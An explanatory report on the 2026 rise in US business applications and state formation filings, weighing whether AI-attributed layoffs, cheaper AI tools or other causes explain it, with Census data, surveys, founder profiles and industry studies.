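# New US business filings and AI-attributed layoffs in 2026

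## The October 2026 claim and how business filings are counted

People who start a business in the United States usually ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a tax number. The Census Bureau counts most of those requests each month as business applications. Business Report's *America’s startup boom is real, but it’s not creating as many jobs* put the total for January to June 2026 at 3.23 million, the highest first-half total on record and 12.1% above the first half of 2025. In the same year, AI became the reason US employers gave most often when they announced job cuts.

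In October 2026 a contributor to *Entrepreneur*, a US magazine for business owners, linked AI-attributed layoffs to new business filings, arguing that laid-off workers were using AI tools to start low-cost businesses. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Is Now the Top Reason for Layoffs* (17 October 2026) also paired the two, citing 120,136 announced job cuts attributed to AI between January and September and a 15% rise in business applications.

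New business filings and AI-attributed layoffs both rose in the same year, which has several possible explanations. Perhaps people who lost their jobs, or feared they would, started working for themselves (the layoff explanation). Perhaps AI made it cheaper for everyone to start a business, including people in secure jobs (the cost explanation). Or filings may have risen mainly for reasons that involve neither AI nor layoffs, and by more than real business activity did (the other-causes explanation). Choosing among these explanations depends a good deal on what the two counts include.

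Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, keeps a monthly tally of job cuts. An announced job cut is a planned staff reduction included in that tally, whether or not the employer later carries it out. The firm sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gave. Its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) has separate totals for economic conditions, closings, restructuring and lost contracts. An AI-attributed job cut is one for which the employer gave AI as the reason.

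*Entrepreneur* ran several pieces on the business boom in 2026. In March, Molly Cavanah argued in *When the Job Market Tightens, Startups Surge* that people create their own opportunities when big companies pull back. In *Business Formation Is Booming. What's Driving the Surge?*, published in August, Cavanah (2026) gave more of the credit to cheap technology and a changing attitude towards steady corporate jobs. The November piece was headlined *AI Is Fueling a New Startup Boom* (2026). Cavanah's commercial position is relevant because she is a vice president at Registered Agents Inc, which the magazine's author page, *Molly Cavanah*, describes as a "business formations and compliance services company". The company's press kit for its *Business Formation Report* names her as the report's primary analyst.

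Registered Agents Inc sells services to people who register companies, so it gains when more of them do. Its numbers are still useful, and journalists quote them widely, but the company's commercial interest is a reason to check what they count before accepting the word "boom". Cavanah concedes in the August article that some filings create shell companies, or companies that exist only to protect their owners from liability.

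### From a tax form to a monthly figure

The tax number is an Employer Identification Number (EIN), which applicants get by filing IRS Form SS-4. Despite the name, a business with no employees can have one. An EIN is free, and having one does not show that the business has ever sold anything. The form asks for the business's legal structure, its line of work, whether it expects to hire and, if so, the date of its first wages. The Census Bureau uses those answers to separate applications that look serious from the rest.

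The headline number of business applications excludes several kinds of filing, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). The Bureau drops applications for estates, trusts and tax liens, and any from outside the 50 states and the District of Columbia or without a usable location. It also drops certain kinds of farming and public administration, where few applicants go on to run a payroll, along with private households, some financial services, and civic and social organisations.

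Software then assigns each application an industry code. A program searches the business name and the description on the form for known patterns, which was enough to classify over 80% of applications in 2020. A machine-learning model classifies many of the rest. The Bureau revisits the codes for five years as it receives better information from other agencies.

The Bureau then adjusts the counts for seasonality. Applications follow a strong yearly pattern, so raw changes from one month to the next would mostly reflect the time of year. The Bureau estimates and removes each state's usual seasonal pattern, then adds the states together for the national figure. It adjusts industries separately at the national level, so the industry figures may not add up exactly to the total.

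The Bureau uses administrative records rather than a survey, so its counts have no sampling error. They can still be wrong because applicants fill in forms incorrectly, coders and programs misread them, and the rules change. In May 2019, for instance, the IRS began requiring the Social Security number or individual taxpayer identification number of a responsible person on each form, which stopped existing entities from using one EIN to apply for more. The Bureau does not receive that part of the form and says it cannot draw conclusions about the effect on its series.

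Once a year the Census Bureau also recalculates its seasonal factors, which changes figures that newspapers reported long before. The most recent update came with the January 2026 release on 11 February, two months late. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, November 2025* (2025) had announced that delay and the rescheduling of the September and October 2025 figures to a single release day in December. Anyone who compares autumn 2026 with autumn 2025 is therefore using base months that were published late and revised within a couple of months.

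### The four application series and the projections

The Bureau publishes four application series. The headline series includes the other three, and the two narrowest overlap because a corporation that gives a date for its first payday is counted in both. The Bureau also publishes projected formations, estimates of how many of a month's applications will become employer businesses (those that pay wages to at least one person). The February 2026 figures show the rough proportions.

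| Series | What it contains | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | All EIN requests left after the exclusions | 496,443 |
| High-propensity applications | Applications with features that in the past often led to a payroll | 145,918 |
| Planned-wages applications | High-propensity applications that give a date for the first wages | 38,235 |
| Applications from corporations | High-propensity applications from a corporation or personal service corporation | 41,552 |
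| Projected formations, four quarters | Estimated number that will become employers within a year | 28,994 |
| Projected formations, eight quarters | Estimated number that will become employers within two years | 39,399 |

An application counts as high-propensity if it comes from a corporation, says the business is hiring, gives a first wage date, or is for a business in a listed industry. The list includes restaurants and hotels, and parts of construction, manufacturing and health care. The only professional services on it are legal work, architecture and engineering. A laid-off marketing manager or programmer who sets up alone as a consultant, without incorporating or planning to hire, meets none of these tests. Most businesses of the kind the October article describes would therefore appear only in the headline series.

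Starting with the January 2026 release, the Bureau removed applications associated with internet sales from the high-propensity and corporation series and recalculated both back to their start in 2004. High-propensity figures quoted in older articles may therefore not match the current series for the same month.

February's 28,994 projected formations are a forecast of how many of that month's applicants will have businesses that owe payroll tax for the first time within four quarters, not a count of businesses that opened in February. The Bureau uses a statistical model of how likely an application is to become an employer, because payroll records arrive slowly. As of the February release, actual four-quarter results were available only for applications made through December 2022. Every statement about how many 2026 applicants will hire is therefore a projection, and the records that could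 show whether AI has changed what applicants go on to do are some years away.

Economists still use the headline series because it is available quickly and has had some predictive value. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system, compared applications since 2006 with the number of new private workplaces and found that the two had historically moved closely together. It interpreted the rise in applications since early 2025 as a sign that new businesses were likely to follow. However, its workplace data ended in the second quarter of 2025, before any of the 2026 filings.

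### State formation filings

Registered Agents Inc's monthly report counts state formation filings, which create a limited liability company (LLC), a corporation or a similar entity under state law. Press coverage often calls these "new businesses" and treats them as interchangeable with the Census figures, which measure something different.

State business formations and business applications overlap but don't match. A self-employed decorator can get an EIN without registering a company. A landlord might register a separate LLC for each of four buildings, and a single-owner LLC with no staff often doesn't need an EIN for federal income tax. The state count tends to be higher. Cavanah's March article gave more than 5.9 million state formations for 2025, compared with roughly 5.7 million business applications.

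The state where a business files is weak evidence of where anyone works. According to Cavanah's August account, Delaware received 31,015 filings and Wyoming 23,224 in May 2026, together nearly a tenth of the national total, though both states have very few people. Many of Wyoming's filers are online firms, holding companies and single-owner LLCs that choose the state for its low costs, light taxes and privacy.

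State figures also change after their first release, sometimes by a lot. *Business formations hit all-time high as ‘under-employed’ Americans turn to side hustles* (Pringle, 2026) gave the April count as 560,194. Cavanah later put May at 558,693 and described that as 5.5% below April, which implies that April had been revised up to about 591,000. In a press release of 25 June, Registered Agents Inc (2026) raised the May count to 565,500 and its year-on-year growth from 10% to 12%. The August article still gave the lower figure.

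These differences don't make the state count worse than the federal one. It comes out quickly and includes companies that never apply for an EIN. But many founders file both forms within days of each other, so a rise in one count does not independently confirm a rise in the other. A growth rate from one count also should not be combined with a total from the other.

### The record up to October 2026

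In 2018 and 2019, business applications ran at a little under 300,000 a month. They dipped when the pandemic began, then jumped, passing 500,000 in July 2020. They later fell from that peak but never returned to the old level. The *New York Times*, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The small business boom* (2026), put the 2025 total at 5.7 million, the most in the two decades of the series. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) put it at 5.6 million, drawing on a research note from the trading firm Citadel Securities. The gap could be due to rounding, if the true figure is near 5.65 million, or to the Census Bureau's revisions.

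At 5.7 million, the average month of 2025 had about 475,000 applications. Most of the climb from the pre-pandemic level had thus happened before 2026 began, and what the October claim has to explain is the further step from there. The months of 2026 look like this, after seasonal adjustment:

| Month of 2026 | Business applications | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 527,000 | Worked back from February's 5.8% fall |
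| February | 496,443 | First published figure |
| March | below 500,000 | Implied by a run above 500,000 that began in April |
| April | above 500,000 | Same run |
| May | above 500,000 | Same run |
| June | 531,423 | First published figure; later about 535,500 |
| July | 578,926 | First published figure |
| August | about 532,000 | Worked back from September's 0.5% rise |
| September | 534,947 | First published figure |
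| October | 501,609 | First published figure |

*Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026), published in late November, reports a seven-month run ending in October, so the run in the table starts in April. The revised June figure is calculated from the August release of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026), which put July 8.1% above June. The August and September figures come from the October release of the same statistics.

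These monthly figures are hard to reconcile with the half-year total of 3.23 million. Subtracting January, February and June leaves about 1.67 million applications for March, April and May. If March was under 500,000, April and May must have averaged more than 585,000 each, which is higher than July. More likely, the half-year total adds up raw counts without seasonal adjustment. It is useful for comparing the first halves of different years, but unreliable for estimating missing months.

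Filings have been more uneven this year than the word "climbing" suggests. They spiked in July, lost nearly all of that gain in August, and were about 6% lower in October than in September. A single industry can cause swings this large. In February, total applications fell by roughly 30,600 from January, while retail trade applications fell by about 32,500, or 29.7%. Applications outside retail were flat or slightly up overall, and those in professional services, which includes most consultants, rose 4.7%. Retail accounted for the whole drop, but the total alone would have suggested that Americans in general had become less interested in starting businesses.

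### What the 15% compares

IBTimes UK's summary line gives no base period for the 15% rise. It is doubtful that the figure covers January to September, even though it appears next to AI-attributed job cuts "through September 2026". Applications in the first half were up 12.1%, so a 15% rise over nine months would need a third quarter about 21% above the third quarter of 2025. Monthly applications averaged about 549,000 from July to September 2026, about 15.5% above the 2025 monthly average, so the third-quarter rise could reach 21% only if the summer of 2025 had been unusually weak.

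The 15% figure fits a comparison of September 2026 with September 2025 better, since that implies about 465,000 applications in September 2025, close to that year's monthly average. A comparison of the third quarters would fit about as well. The 15% therefore probably describes a recent month or quarter, while the job-cut total beside it covers nine months. The 12.1% rise for the first half is the safer measure of how much applications had risen from 2025 to 2026.

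In March, Fortune (2026) reported that high-propensity applications were 15.1% higher in January 2026 than in January 2025. That figure covers a narrower series and a single month, and it is unrelated to the 15% in the October claim.

January also shows how much a yearly growth rate depends on the month it is measured against. If high-propensity applications had been 5% higher in January 2025, the same number of applications in January 2026 would have been a rise of 9.6%, about a third less than the 15.1% *Fortune* reported.

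State filings had the opposite problem with the same month. BenefitsPRO (2026) reported 540,296 state formations in January 2026, level with January 2025, which had been a record. For November 2025, Registered Agents Inc (2025) counted only 467,098 but reported 22% yearly growth, because November 2024 had been much weaker. Filings rose by about 73,000 between November and January, while the yearly growth rate fell from 22% to zero.

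Year-on-year growth in the federal series will soon also be measured against a higher base. Marketplace's *New retail business applications are up, according to Census data* (2025) reported that applications in November 2025 were already more than 20% above the year before. If applications in November 2026 stay at October's level of about 500,000, year-on-year growth will probably be well below 15%, which would be very weak evidence that people had stopped starting businesses.

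## The view that layoffs push workers to start businesses

Supporters of the layoff explanation think that people make their own work when employers stop offering it. Cavanah said people are "not waiting for someone else to create their job". BenefitsPRO told human resources managers that "when fewer doors are open, more people build their own." It added that people who would have been job candidates six months earlier were now registering companies and working as consultants and contractors.

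The filings can't confirm this view because neither the federal tax-number form nor a state registration form includes a question about whether the founder has just lost a job. Supporters therefore rely on economic reasoning, surveys and the stories of individual founders.

### From a lost job to a filing

An employee who starts a business gives up a full salary, but someone who has just lost a job gives up only what they would have earned after finding another. Suppose a laid-off manager who earned $8,000 a month wants to spend six months building a business instead of looking for work. She gives up about $40,000 in pay if a similar job would take one month to find, but only about $8,000 if it would take five. Slow hiring therefore makes starting a business more attractive, even if the business's prospects haven't improved.

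Hiring was slow at the start of 2026. Employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January and plans to hire only 5,306 people, according to Challenger figures cited by BenefitsPRO. The cuts were the highest for any January since 2009, and the hiring plans were the lowest for any January since 2009, when the firm began tracking them. In *I Was Laid Off Then Founded a Business* (2026), the founder of a marketing agency describes losing a job in 2024, seeing more candidates than openings, and deciding it was worth building "something small, at least for a couple of years".

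The new founder then needs money to live on until customers pay. Severance pay and savings can cover the first few months, especially for a well-paid office worker whose business needs a laptop but no premises. Former work contacts may become customers. CPA Practice Advisor's *Top 5 Skills to Start a Business After a Layoff in 2026* includes the advice that first customers "will almost always come from your existing network". The former employer can also be a customer, since it may still need some of the work done. BenefitsPRO warned employers to check the legal status of former staff they bring back as contractors.

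Finally, AI tools can do work that the founder would otherwise have paid for, such as building a website. This helps people in secure jobs just as much, so it can't distinguish the layoff explanation from the cost explanation. Only the layoff explanation claims that losing a job, or expecting to, makes someone start a business they would not have started otherwise.

A weak job market can also hurt founders, because customers who have lost their jobs spend less. In *From layoff to launchpad*, a newsletter from the news site Technical.ly, the economist Scott Shane points out that the number of self-employed Americans fell 4.4% between December 2007 and June 2009, during the Great Recession, while the number working for others fell 4.3%. Those are net changes, so more people than usual may have started working for themselves while even more gave up. Even if business creation surges when the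 job market tightens, as Cavanah says, the number of people in business can still fall.

A laid-off worker can also become self-employed without filing anything. A designer, for example, can freelance under her own name. According to VentureBeat's *The Survivalist Founder*, 47% of people earned money from a side hustle in the past year, but only one in five had registered a business. The article predicts that continuing layoffs will lead many of the rest to register. If so, part of the rise in filings would come from side businesses that already existed.

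### Filing before the layoff comes

Some people may start a business while they still have a job because they expect to lose it. The clearest example is Agnes Kim, described in GeekWire's *Game over, new routine* (2026). Kim joined Microsoft in 2018 and became a director in charge of expanding its Xbox games business in Asia. From early 2023, Xbox had a round of layoffs roughly every six months. She told GeekWire that she felt "a sense of impending doom".

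Kim began working on a Korean skincare business in late 2025, during nights and weekends. She formed an LLC in March 2026 and ran focus groups by May. Microsoft cut her job in July, along with about 1,600 others at Xbox, and two days later she announced the business on LinkedIn. She shipped her first orders in August, selling four-product kits for $179 and smaller sets for $99. A shop near Seattle also stocks them. Kim used Anthropic's Claude to help with strategy and the coding tool Lovable to build her website and a skin quiz without hiring a developer. She still had to handle customs paperwork and federal labelling rules herself. GeekWire gives no sales figures.

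Kim's case supports the idea that fear of a layoff can lead to a filing. It also complicates comparing monthly layoffs with monthly filings, because her LLC counts as a March filing in the state data and she lost her job four months later. Her case is weaker evidence about AI-attributed layoffs, because GeekWire links the years of cuts at Xbox to gaming demand settling down after the pandemic, and Kim already wanted to become an entrepreneur.

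The fear of being laid off can affect many more workers than layoffs do. In News Times' *When firms go low, employees go solo* (2026), the labour economist Guy Berger notes that AI-related cuts are a small fraction of all US layoffs, but the article also describes highly paid technology workers who increasingly see their jobs as temporary. If even a small share of them form companies as a precaution, filings could rise more than the number of AI-attributed job cuts would suggest.

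This version of the explanation is hard to test. An employed programmer who registers a company because she fears a layoff looks the same in the filing data as one who registers because AI has made her idea affordable. A survey could tell them apart, but only if it asked about motives. VentureBeat cites a survey by Intuit QuickBooks, an accounting software business, in which 68% of aspiring founders described a "sense of urgency" and 57% planned to start even if the economy got worse. That urgency might come from an insecure job, a promising idea or rising rent.

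In May, Cavanah herself told Pringle that "under-employed" Americans were building side businesses to bridge the gap between rising costs and their limited income. A worker can have that motive without having lost a job or expecting to lose one.

### What unemployed and underemployed people told LegalZoom

The most detailed survey is LegalZoom's *Interest in Entrepreneurship Among Un- and Underemployed Americans* (2026). LegalZoom, an online legal services company, surveyed 682 unemployed adults and 595 it considered underemployed, meaning that they worked too few hours or in jobs that didn't match their skills or experience. Respondents were aged 18 to 60 and answered online over two weeks in December 2025. LegalZoom screened them for a mix of ages, genders and incomes.

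Sixty-two percent of respondents said they were somewhat or very likely to start a business within 12 months, including 26% who said very likely. Sixty-nine percent found self-employment at least somewhat more appealing than a traditional job. These high percentages fit the view that layoffs lead people who are short of work to start businesses.

However, only 33% of respondents had experienced a layoff, a cut in hours or a pay cut in the previous 12 months. Of those, 41% said it had influenced their interest in starting a business "a lot", or about 14% of everyone surveyed. Among affected respondents, 53% of those aged 45 and over gave that answer, compared with 22% of those aged 18 to 28. When LegalZoom asked what attracted people to business ownership, 60% chose flexibility, 60% chose independence and 27% chose job insecurity.

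Several answers also cast doubt on particular steps in the reasoning:

- **Savings:** 66% said a lack of start-up capital was holding them back, so severance and savings may pay for fewer new businesses than the layoff explanation assumes.
- **First clients:** 62% would start in a different industry from their last job, and only 14% would stay in the same one. Old contacts are less likely to become customers if the founder has moved from software to skincare.
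- **Lost pay:** 72% said a steady income would make them more comfortable starting a business.

Workers who lose their jobs give up less by starting a business, but they also lose the income that makes the risk bearable. Someone like Kim, who built her business while Microsoft was still paying her, may be better placed to file for a new business than someone who has been out of work for months.

LegalZoom's press release (2026) described interest in entrepreneurship as "rising". The survey can't show a rise, because it covers only two weeks and has no earlier round to compare with. It also didn't ask people in secure, suitable jobs the same questions. If half of them also said they were likely to start a business, the 62% would be much less remarkable.

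LegalZoom also did not report how many respondents went on to file. Many people with serious plans never do. The Kauffman Foundation's *Who Doesn't Start a Business in America?* (2020) covers people who had never owned a business, had a specific idea and strong interest within the previous five years, and then deliberately chose not to start or to wait. In LegalZoom's survey, half of respondents thought it was a bad time to start a business, while 36% thought it was a good one.

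LegalZoom and Cavanah's employer both sell company formation services, so they gain if unemployed people register businesses. The VentureBeat article promotes another seller, Tailor Brands, and credits it with 2% of all US LLC formations. According to a note at the end, VentureBeat's newsroom had no part in the article. Devrasen called displaced white-collar workers "accidental entrepreneurs" in an *Entrepreneur India* article about the "gold rush" they were bringing to the formation industry.

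A company's commercial position can also affect whom it surveys. Registered Agents Inc surveys the business owners it serves, and Cavanah reported that 87% of them said in December 2025 that their business was steady or growing. The survey leaves out people who lost a job and found another, or who decided against starting a business. Cavanah also doesn't report how many of the owners had been laid off, so their optimism is little evidence of why they filed.

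### Founders who lost their jobs and founders who left them

The press has found people who lost jobs and went into business. In April 2026, Fortune profiled Sam Brown, 48, who said he had lost his job nine months earlier for reasons related to AI (Fortune, 2026). Brown then joined Fathom AI, a three-person startup in Austin that makes sales software for the medical aesthetics industry. The company had no outside investors or engineering team, and it ran on 12 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

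Fathom AI began with $300. Within 12 weeks its annual recurring revenue had reached an estimated $300,000, according to JBizNews' *This founder was an AI layoff 9 months ago*, a reprint of the Fortune story. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a full year if customers stayed, so the estimate equals about $25,000 a month. Split equally among three people, that would be about $8,300 each before costs. The number of laid-off founders may not match the number of filings, since three people can share one company, as in Brown's case.

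Donald King's case fits less well. Fortune (2025) reported that he launched a marketing agency, AMDK, in December 2024, less than two months after losing his job building AI agents at the accounting firm PwC. King said he had received many job offers from major technology companies, so slow hiring didn't push him to start a business, though the layoff may have. He described clients ranging from small firms to billion-dollar companies but didn't give his earnings.

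Other founders lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, or already had a business to turn to. Kathleen Borgueta lost hers in January 2025, when the Trump administration cut USAID, the US foreign aid agency. She founded Pivoting Parents, a network for people in similar situations, and uses AI to run it alone. The network won her a local entrepreneur award, but according to Malone she was still looking for a sustainable business model. Rania Zheng, an engineer, turned to wellness tours of China after Amazon laid her off. The title of IBTimes UK's *Amazon Layoff Forces Working Mom to Rethink Her Career* (2026) describes her as going "full-time" with the business, which suggests she had started it earlier.

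Some of the best-known founders in press coverage did not lose a job. Garekar (2026) focused on two founders in *AI-linked layoffs in US spark new wave of one-person start-ups*, a report for Singapore's *Business Times*. One of them, Xiaoyin Qu, used to work at Meta, but the article doesn't say that Meta laid her off. Her company sells AI tools to people who want to run a business alone. As Meta began cutting a tenth of its staff, she drove a truck onto its campus with an electronic screen that read "Fired? Start a company before lunch." Qu says that dozens of Meta employees contacted her company, but that doesn't show that they started businesses. News Times, which republished the report, noted that the number was hard to verify.

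The other founder, Lihong Wang, left a trading firm in 2025 and launched Freeport Markets, an investment platform, less than a year later. Within months it had more than 10,000 downloads and tens of millions in trading volume, which is the value of customers' trades. The company keeps at most a small part of that. Wang works with a co-founder and a full-time engineer, so Freeport isn't a one-person startup. He told the newspaper that the company probably wouldn't exist without AI, which makes him a better example of the cost explanation.

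Other sources have the same problem. *From employees to entrepreneurs* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) features Keiontae Bell, who left corporate banking to start a mobile tailoring business. The founders in *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) were university students when they began. *Laid off from tech?* (B2B Marketing Expo, 2025) mentions former Google, Meta and Amazon staff, but the only founder it names, Todd Krise, spent two decades in marketing agencies and now teaches other people to run AI-powered businesses.

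Counts of people who call themselves founders include anyone who adds the title, whether they lost a job, resigned or still have one. The number of LinkedIn users with "founder" as a title has tripled since July 2022, according to Malone, and LegalZoom (2026) cited a 69% rise in a year in US members adding it to their profiles.

Founder profiles also leave out the laid-off workers who did not start businesses. *From coder to shuttle driver* (Nickelsburg, 2026) looked at where Seattle's laid-off technology workers had ended up. One of them, Daniel DePaolo, was a software engineer for *Sports Illustrated* and, after a major layoff there, went to work for a startup that someone else had founded.

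## The view that AI tools make starting a business cheaper for everyone

Supporters of the cost explanation think filings would have risen even if nobody had lost a job, because AI lets people try ideas that were once too expensive.

Economists can't observe how much AI saved each founder, so most compare industries where AI can do a lot of the work with industries where it can do little. They generally find that the number of new businesses grew faster in the first group. But those industries also differ in other ways, and their workers are the most likely to lose their jobs to AI.

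### Work that AI takes over and work it leaves

A founder can ask an AI tool to build a basic website, write advertisements, sort receipts for the accounts, or draft contracts and replies to customers. In *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, Gusto, which sells payroll services to small businesses, lists similar tasks that once required extra staff, including research summaries and data analysis. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, searched company blogs, job adverts and interviews for verifiable evidence of how startups use AI. They found it most often in engineering, marketing and operations, and less often in customer service and accounting.

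Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, point out that coding may become cheaper immediately, but a founder still has to find customers, get approvals, arrange distribution and learn whether anyone wants the product. Agnes Kim, the former Xbox director, still had to handle her own customs paperwork. Founders are also still liable for contracts that an AI tool drafted badly.

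Nearly 60% of founders on Gusto's platform who started a business in 2025 said they used AI, and half said it made starting cheaper and faster, according to the *New York Times* report quoted by Marginal Revolution. Gusto's customers are mostly businesses that pay someone, so the survey probably leaves out many solo founders. Founders who saved money with AI might also have started a business without it.

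### A first-year budget

Suppose a consultant starts a one-person business. The prices below are round assumptions for illustration, not suppliers' actual prices.

| First-year cost | With bought-in help | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Website | $3,000 | $300 |
| Marketing copy | $2,000 | $0 |
| Bookkeeping | $2,400 | $600 for a year-end check |
| Replies to customers | $1,200 | $0 |
| Contracts | $1,500 | $500 for a lawyer's review |
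| AI subscriptions | $0 | $600 |
| Registration, licences and insurance | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Finding customers | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$13,600** | **$5,500** |

Her cash costs fall by about 60%, but the budget leaves out her own hours. She now has to instruct the tools and correct work that a designer or bookkeeper used to deliver, so part of the saving comes from her doing more of the work herself.

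The 60% figure also leaves out any salary she gives up. Esposito and Zhang put average pay at $68,300 per payroll job in 2023. If she leaves a job at that salary, the full cost of her first year falls by only about 10%, from $81,900 to $73,800. Her costs fall by the full 60% if she keeps her job and works on the business in the evenings, or if she has no job and little chance of finding one soon.

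Cheaper tools should therefore matter most to people who aren't giving up a salary. Ideas that might earn $10,000 in a year are probably much more common than ideas that might earn $75,000, and an $8,100 saving makes many of the smaller ones worth trying. This should help people starting side businesses and people who have just lost their jobs. Layoffs and cheap tools could each increase the other's effect on filings.

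### Why attempts should rise faster than successes

If a successful business would be worth $100,000 to its founder and trying costs $13,600, the idea is worth trying only when its chance of success is at least 13.6%. If the cost falls to $5,500, a 5.5% chance is enough. The ideas that become worth trying are therefore riskier than the ones people were already trying.

Suppose 100 people would have started a business anyway, with an average 25% chance of success, and lower startup costs bring in another 100 with an average 9% chance. Successes rise from 25 to 34, but the success rate falls from 25% to 17%, even though no one's odds have worsened. This assumes that AI lowers the cost of starting a business without changing founders' chances of success.

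Product Hunt, a website where people launch new digital products, shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025. Launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams.

Much of the growth came from products that their makers didn't update in the following 12 months, and teams' share of the top daily rankings rose. The move towards solo launches was strongest in categories that teams used to dominate, such as financial technology, which fits the idea that AI can substitute for a co-founder's skills.

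These results measure attempts, many of which were small. A Product Hunt launch doesn't require a company or an EIN, so a 40% rise in launches doesn't imply a similar rise in business applications. The 90% figure compares solo founders with teams, which probably used AI too.

*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, gives more direct evidence that the growth happened because starting a business became cheaper. Its AI Assistance Score measures how much AI can help with the early tasks of starting a firm in each industry. Language models produced the score from business handbooks and case studies, and a survey of 582 new US entrepreneurs served as a check. After ChatGPT's release, firm formation rose over 10% more in industries with higher scores.

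The dissertation tests three possible reasons: cheaper experiments, a shift in where investors put their money, and AI filling gaps in founders' skills. Only the first has support. Growth was concentrated in industries where AI was useful and founders need to experiment. But firms founded in those industries after ChatGPT's release were more likely to survive, which would not be expected from the simple arithmetic above.

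### How the industry comparisons work

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers score each industry for AI exposure, meaning how much of its usual work AI can do or help with. They then compare new business growth in more and less exposed industries before and after AI tools became widely available, which they usually date to ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

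Suppose filings then rose 16% in exposed industries and 12% in the others. A strong economy should have raised filings in both groups, so the researcher attributes only the extra four percentage points to AI. That is reasonable if filings in both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they can only check whether the two groups grew at the same rate before AI arrived.

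The subtraction also removes any effect AI had on both groups. A plumber can use AI to write a website about as easily as a consultant can. If AI caused half of the 12% rise in the less exposed industries, the method would still give an effect of four points. The method is therefore poorly suited to measuring the full effect of a tool that makes starting a business cheaper for everyone. The total effect could be large even if the estimate is small, and an estimate of any size doesn't show how much of the national rise AI caused.

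### New firms in exposed industries

Bena and colleagues scored tasks by how often people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for them in December 2024, and scored each industry by the jobs it contains. With Census data from January 2020 to April 2025, they compared about 20 broad sectors before and after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out. Monthly business applications rose 3.8% more in sectors with above-median scores than in the others, and applications from corporations rose 5.5% more.

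Their better-known figure of 20% comes from Data Axle, a commercial database of US businesses that let them compare much narrower industries. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of new firms rose by over 20% more in the exposed industries. However, their summary statistics imply that the sample contains only about 18,000 new firms a year, compared with 5.7 million business applications in 2025. The 20% figure may be right for the firms in that database, but 3.8% is the better guide to applications.

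The location of the new firms supports the cost explanation. In exposed industries, entry grew by an extra 20% or more outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital, with no measurable extra growth in those three states. This pattern would be expected if AI mainly helped founders who couldn't easily raise money or hire specialists.

But some founders started firms because AI gave them something new to sell. Among startups founded in 2023 or later that Bena and colleagues could classify, 42.8% offered products or services that depended on generative AI. Lower costs may have helped those founders too, but many of their businesses could not have existed in 2021, regardless of cost. So even a reliable estimate of AI's effect on the number of new businesses would not measure the effect of lower costs alone.

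New startups may also have raised their industry's score by using Claude, since the scores are based on AI activity from December 2024. Bena and colleagues got similar results with a score built from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to Claude's users explains the finding, but it doesn't fully resolve the timing problem.

### Applications by sector up to March 2026

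Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, a preliminary working paper, used an exposure index from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The index links AI's abilities to occupations and then to the industries that employ them. Gallacher compared Census applications in October 2022 and March 2026 across 19 sectors, including these:

| Sector | AI exposure | October 2022 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
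| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 18,100 | 19,300 | +6.7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | 52,600 | 76,700 | +45.8% |
| Management of companies | 1.70 | 3,200 | 6,300 | +95.1% |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.59 | 25,100 | 33,100 | +31.8% |
| Retail trade | -0.05 | 69,900 | 77,200 | +10.4% |
| Construction | -1.10 | 42,900 | 46,000 | +7.1% |
| Hotels and restaurants | -1.12 | 23,400 | 26,800 | +14.3% |

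On average, each extra point of exposure was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications, but the fit is loose. Finance had the highest exposure of the 19 sectors but grew slightly less than construction. The fastest growth was in management of companies, a small category that includes holding companies, where cheap websites and marketing copy are unlikely to matter much. Without that sector, the same calculation on Gallacher's figures gives about 10 points instead of 15.

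Professional services gained about 24,000 monthly applications, roughly two fifths of the net increase across all 19 sectors. The sector includes many of the consultants and programmers who could use AI to work alone, as well as many of the people who might fear losing a job to AI.

Exposed sectors pulled slightly ahead in early 2023, but the gap then faded for about a year. It reappeared in spring 2024 and grew until the data ended in March 2026. Gallacher suggests that people experimented with ChatGPT at first and that AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks, later cut costs further. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not directly measure founders' costs or their use of agents.

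Other versions of the test gave weaker evidence. Gallacher's estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero both when he averaged the whole period after ChatGPT's release and when he compared states. Across 83 narrower industries, the relationship appeared only when he gave more weight to industries with more applications.

*AI-merican Exceptionalism* (Flight, 2026), a July note to Citadel Securities clients, reported that business applications had risen 24% since ChatGPT's release and that the sectors most exposed to AI had some of the strongest growth. The sector chart is Gallacher's, so the note doesn't independently confirm his result.

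The 24% and the chart also seem to cover different periods. Gallacher's sectors add up to about 419,000 applications in October 2022 and 478,000 in March 2026, a rise of only 14%. Flight probably used a later month, after applications had passed 500,000. By October 2026, the rise since October 2022 was about 20%. These totals don't measure AI's contribution, because they also reflect everything else that changed over the four years.

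Flight's own argument is mainly about firm size. Economists call the smallest output at which a firm can keep its average costs low its minimum efficient scale. A small firm might need an accountant, a supply chain manager and an office administrator but not be able to afford all three. If AI lets one employee cover parts of each job, the firm can compete while it's still small.

As evidence, Flight cites data from the venture capital firm Sequoia, a shareholder in Citadel Securities. The median startup raising its first main round of investment had five employees before early 2023 and four afterwards. Flight acknowledges that interest rates were rising and hiring was weakening at the same time. The drop also came one quarter after ChatGPT's release, which seems early for AI to have changed how many people startups needed.

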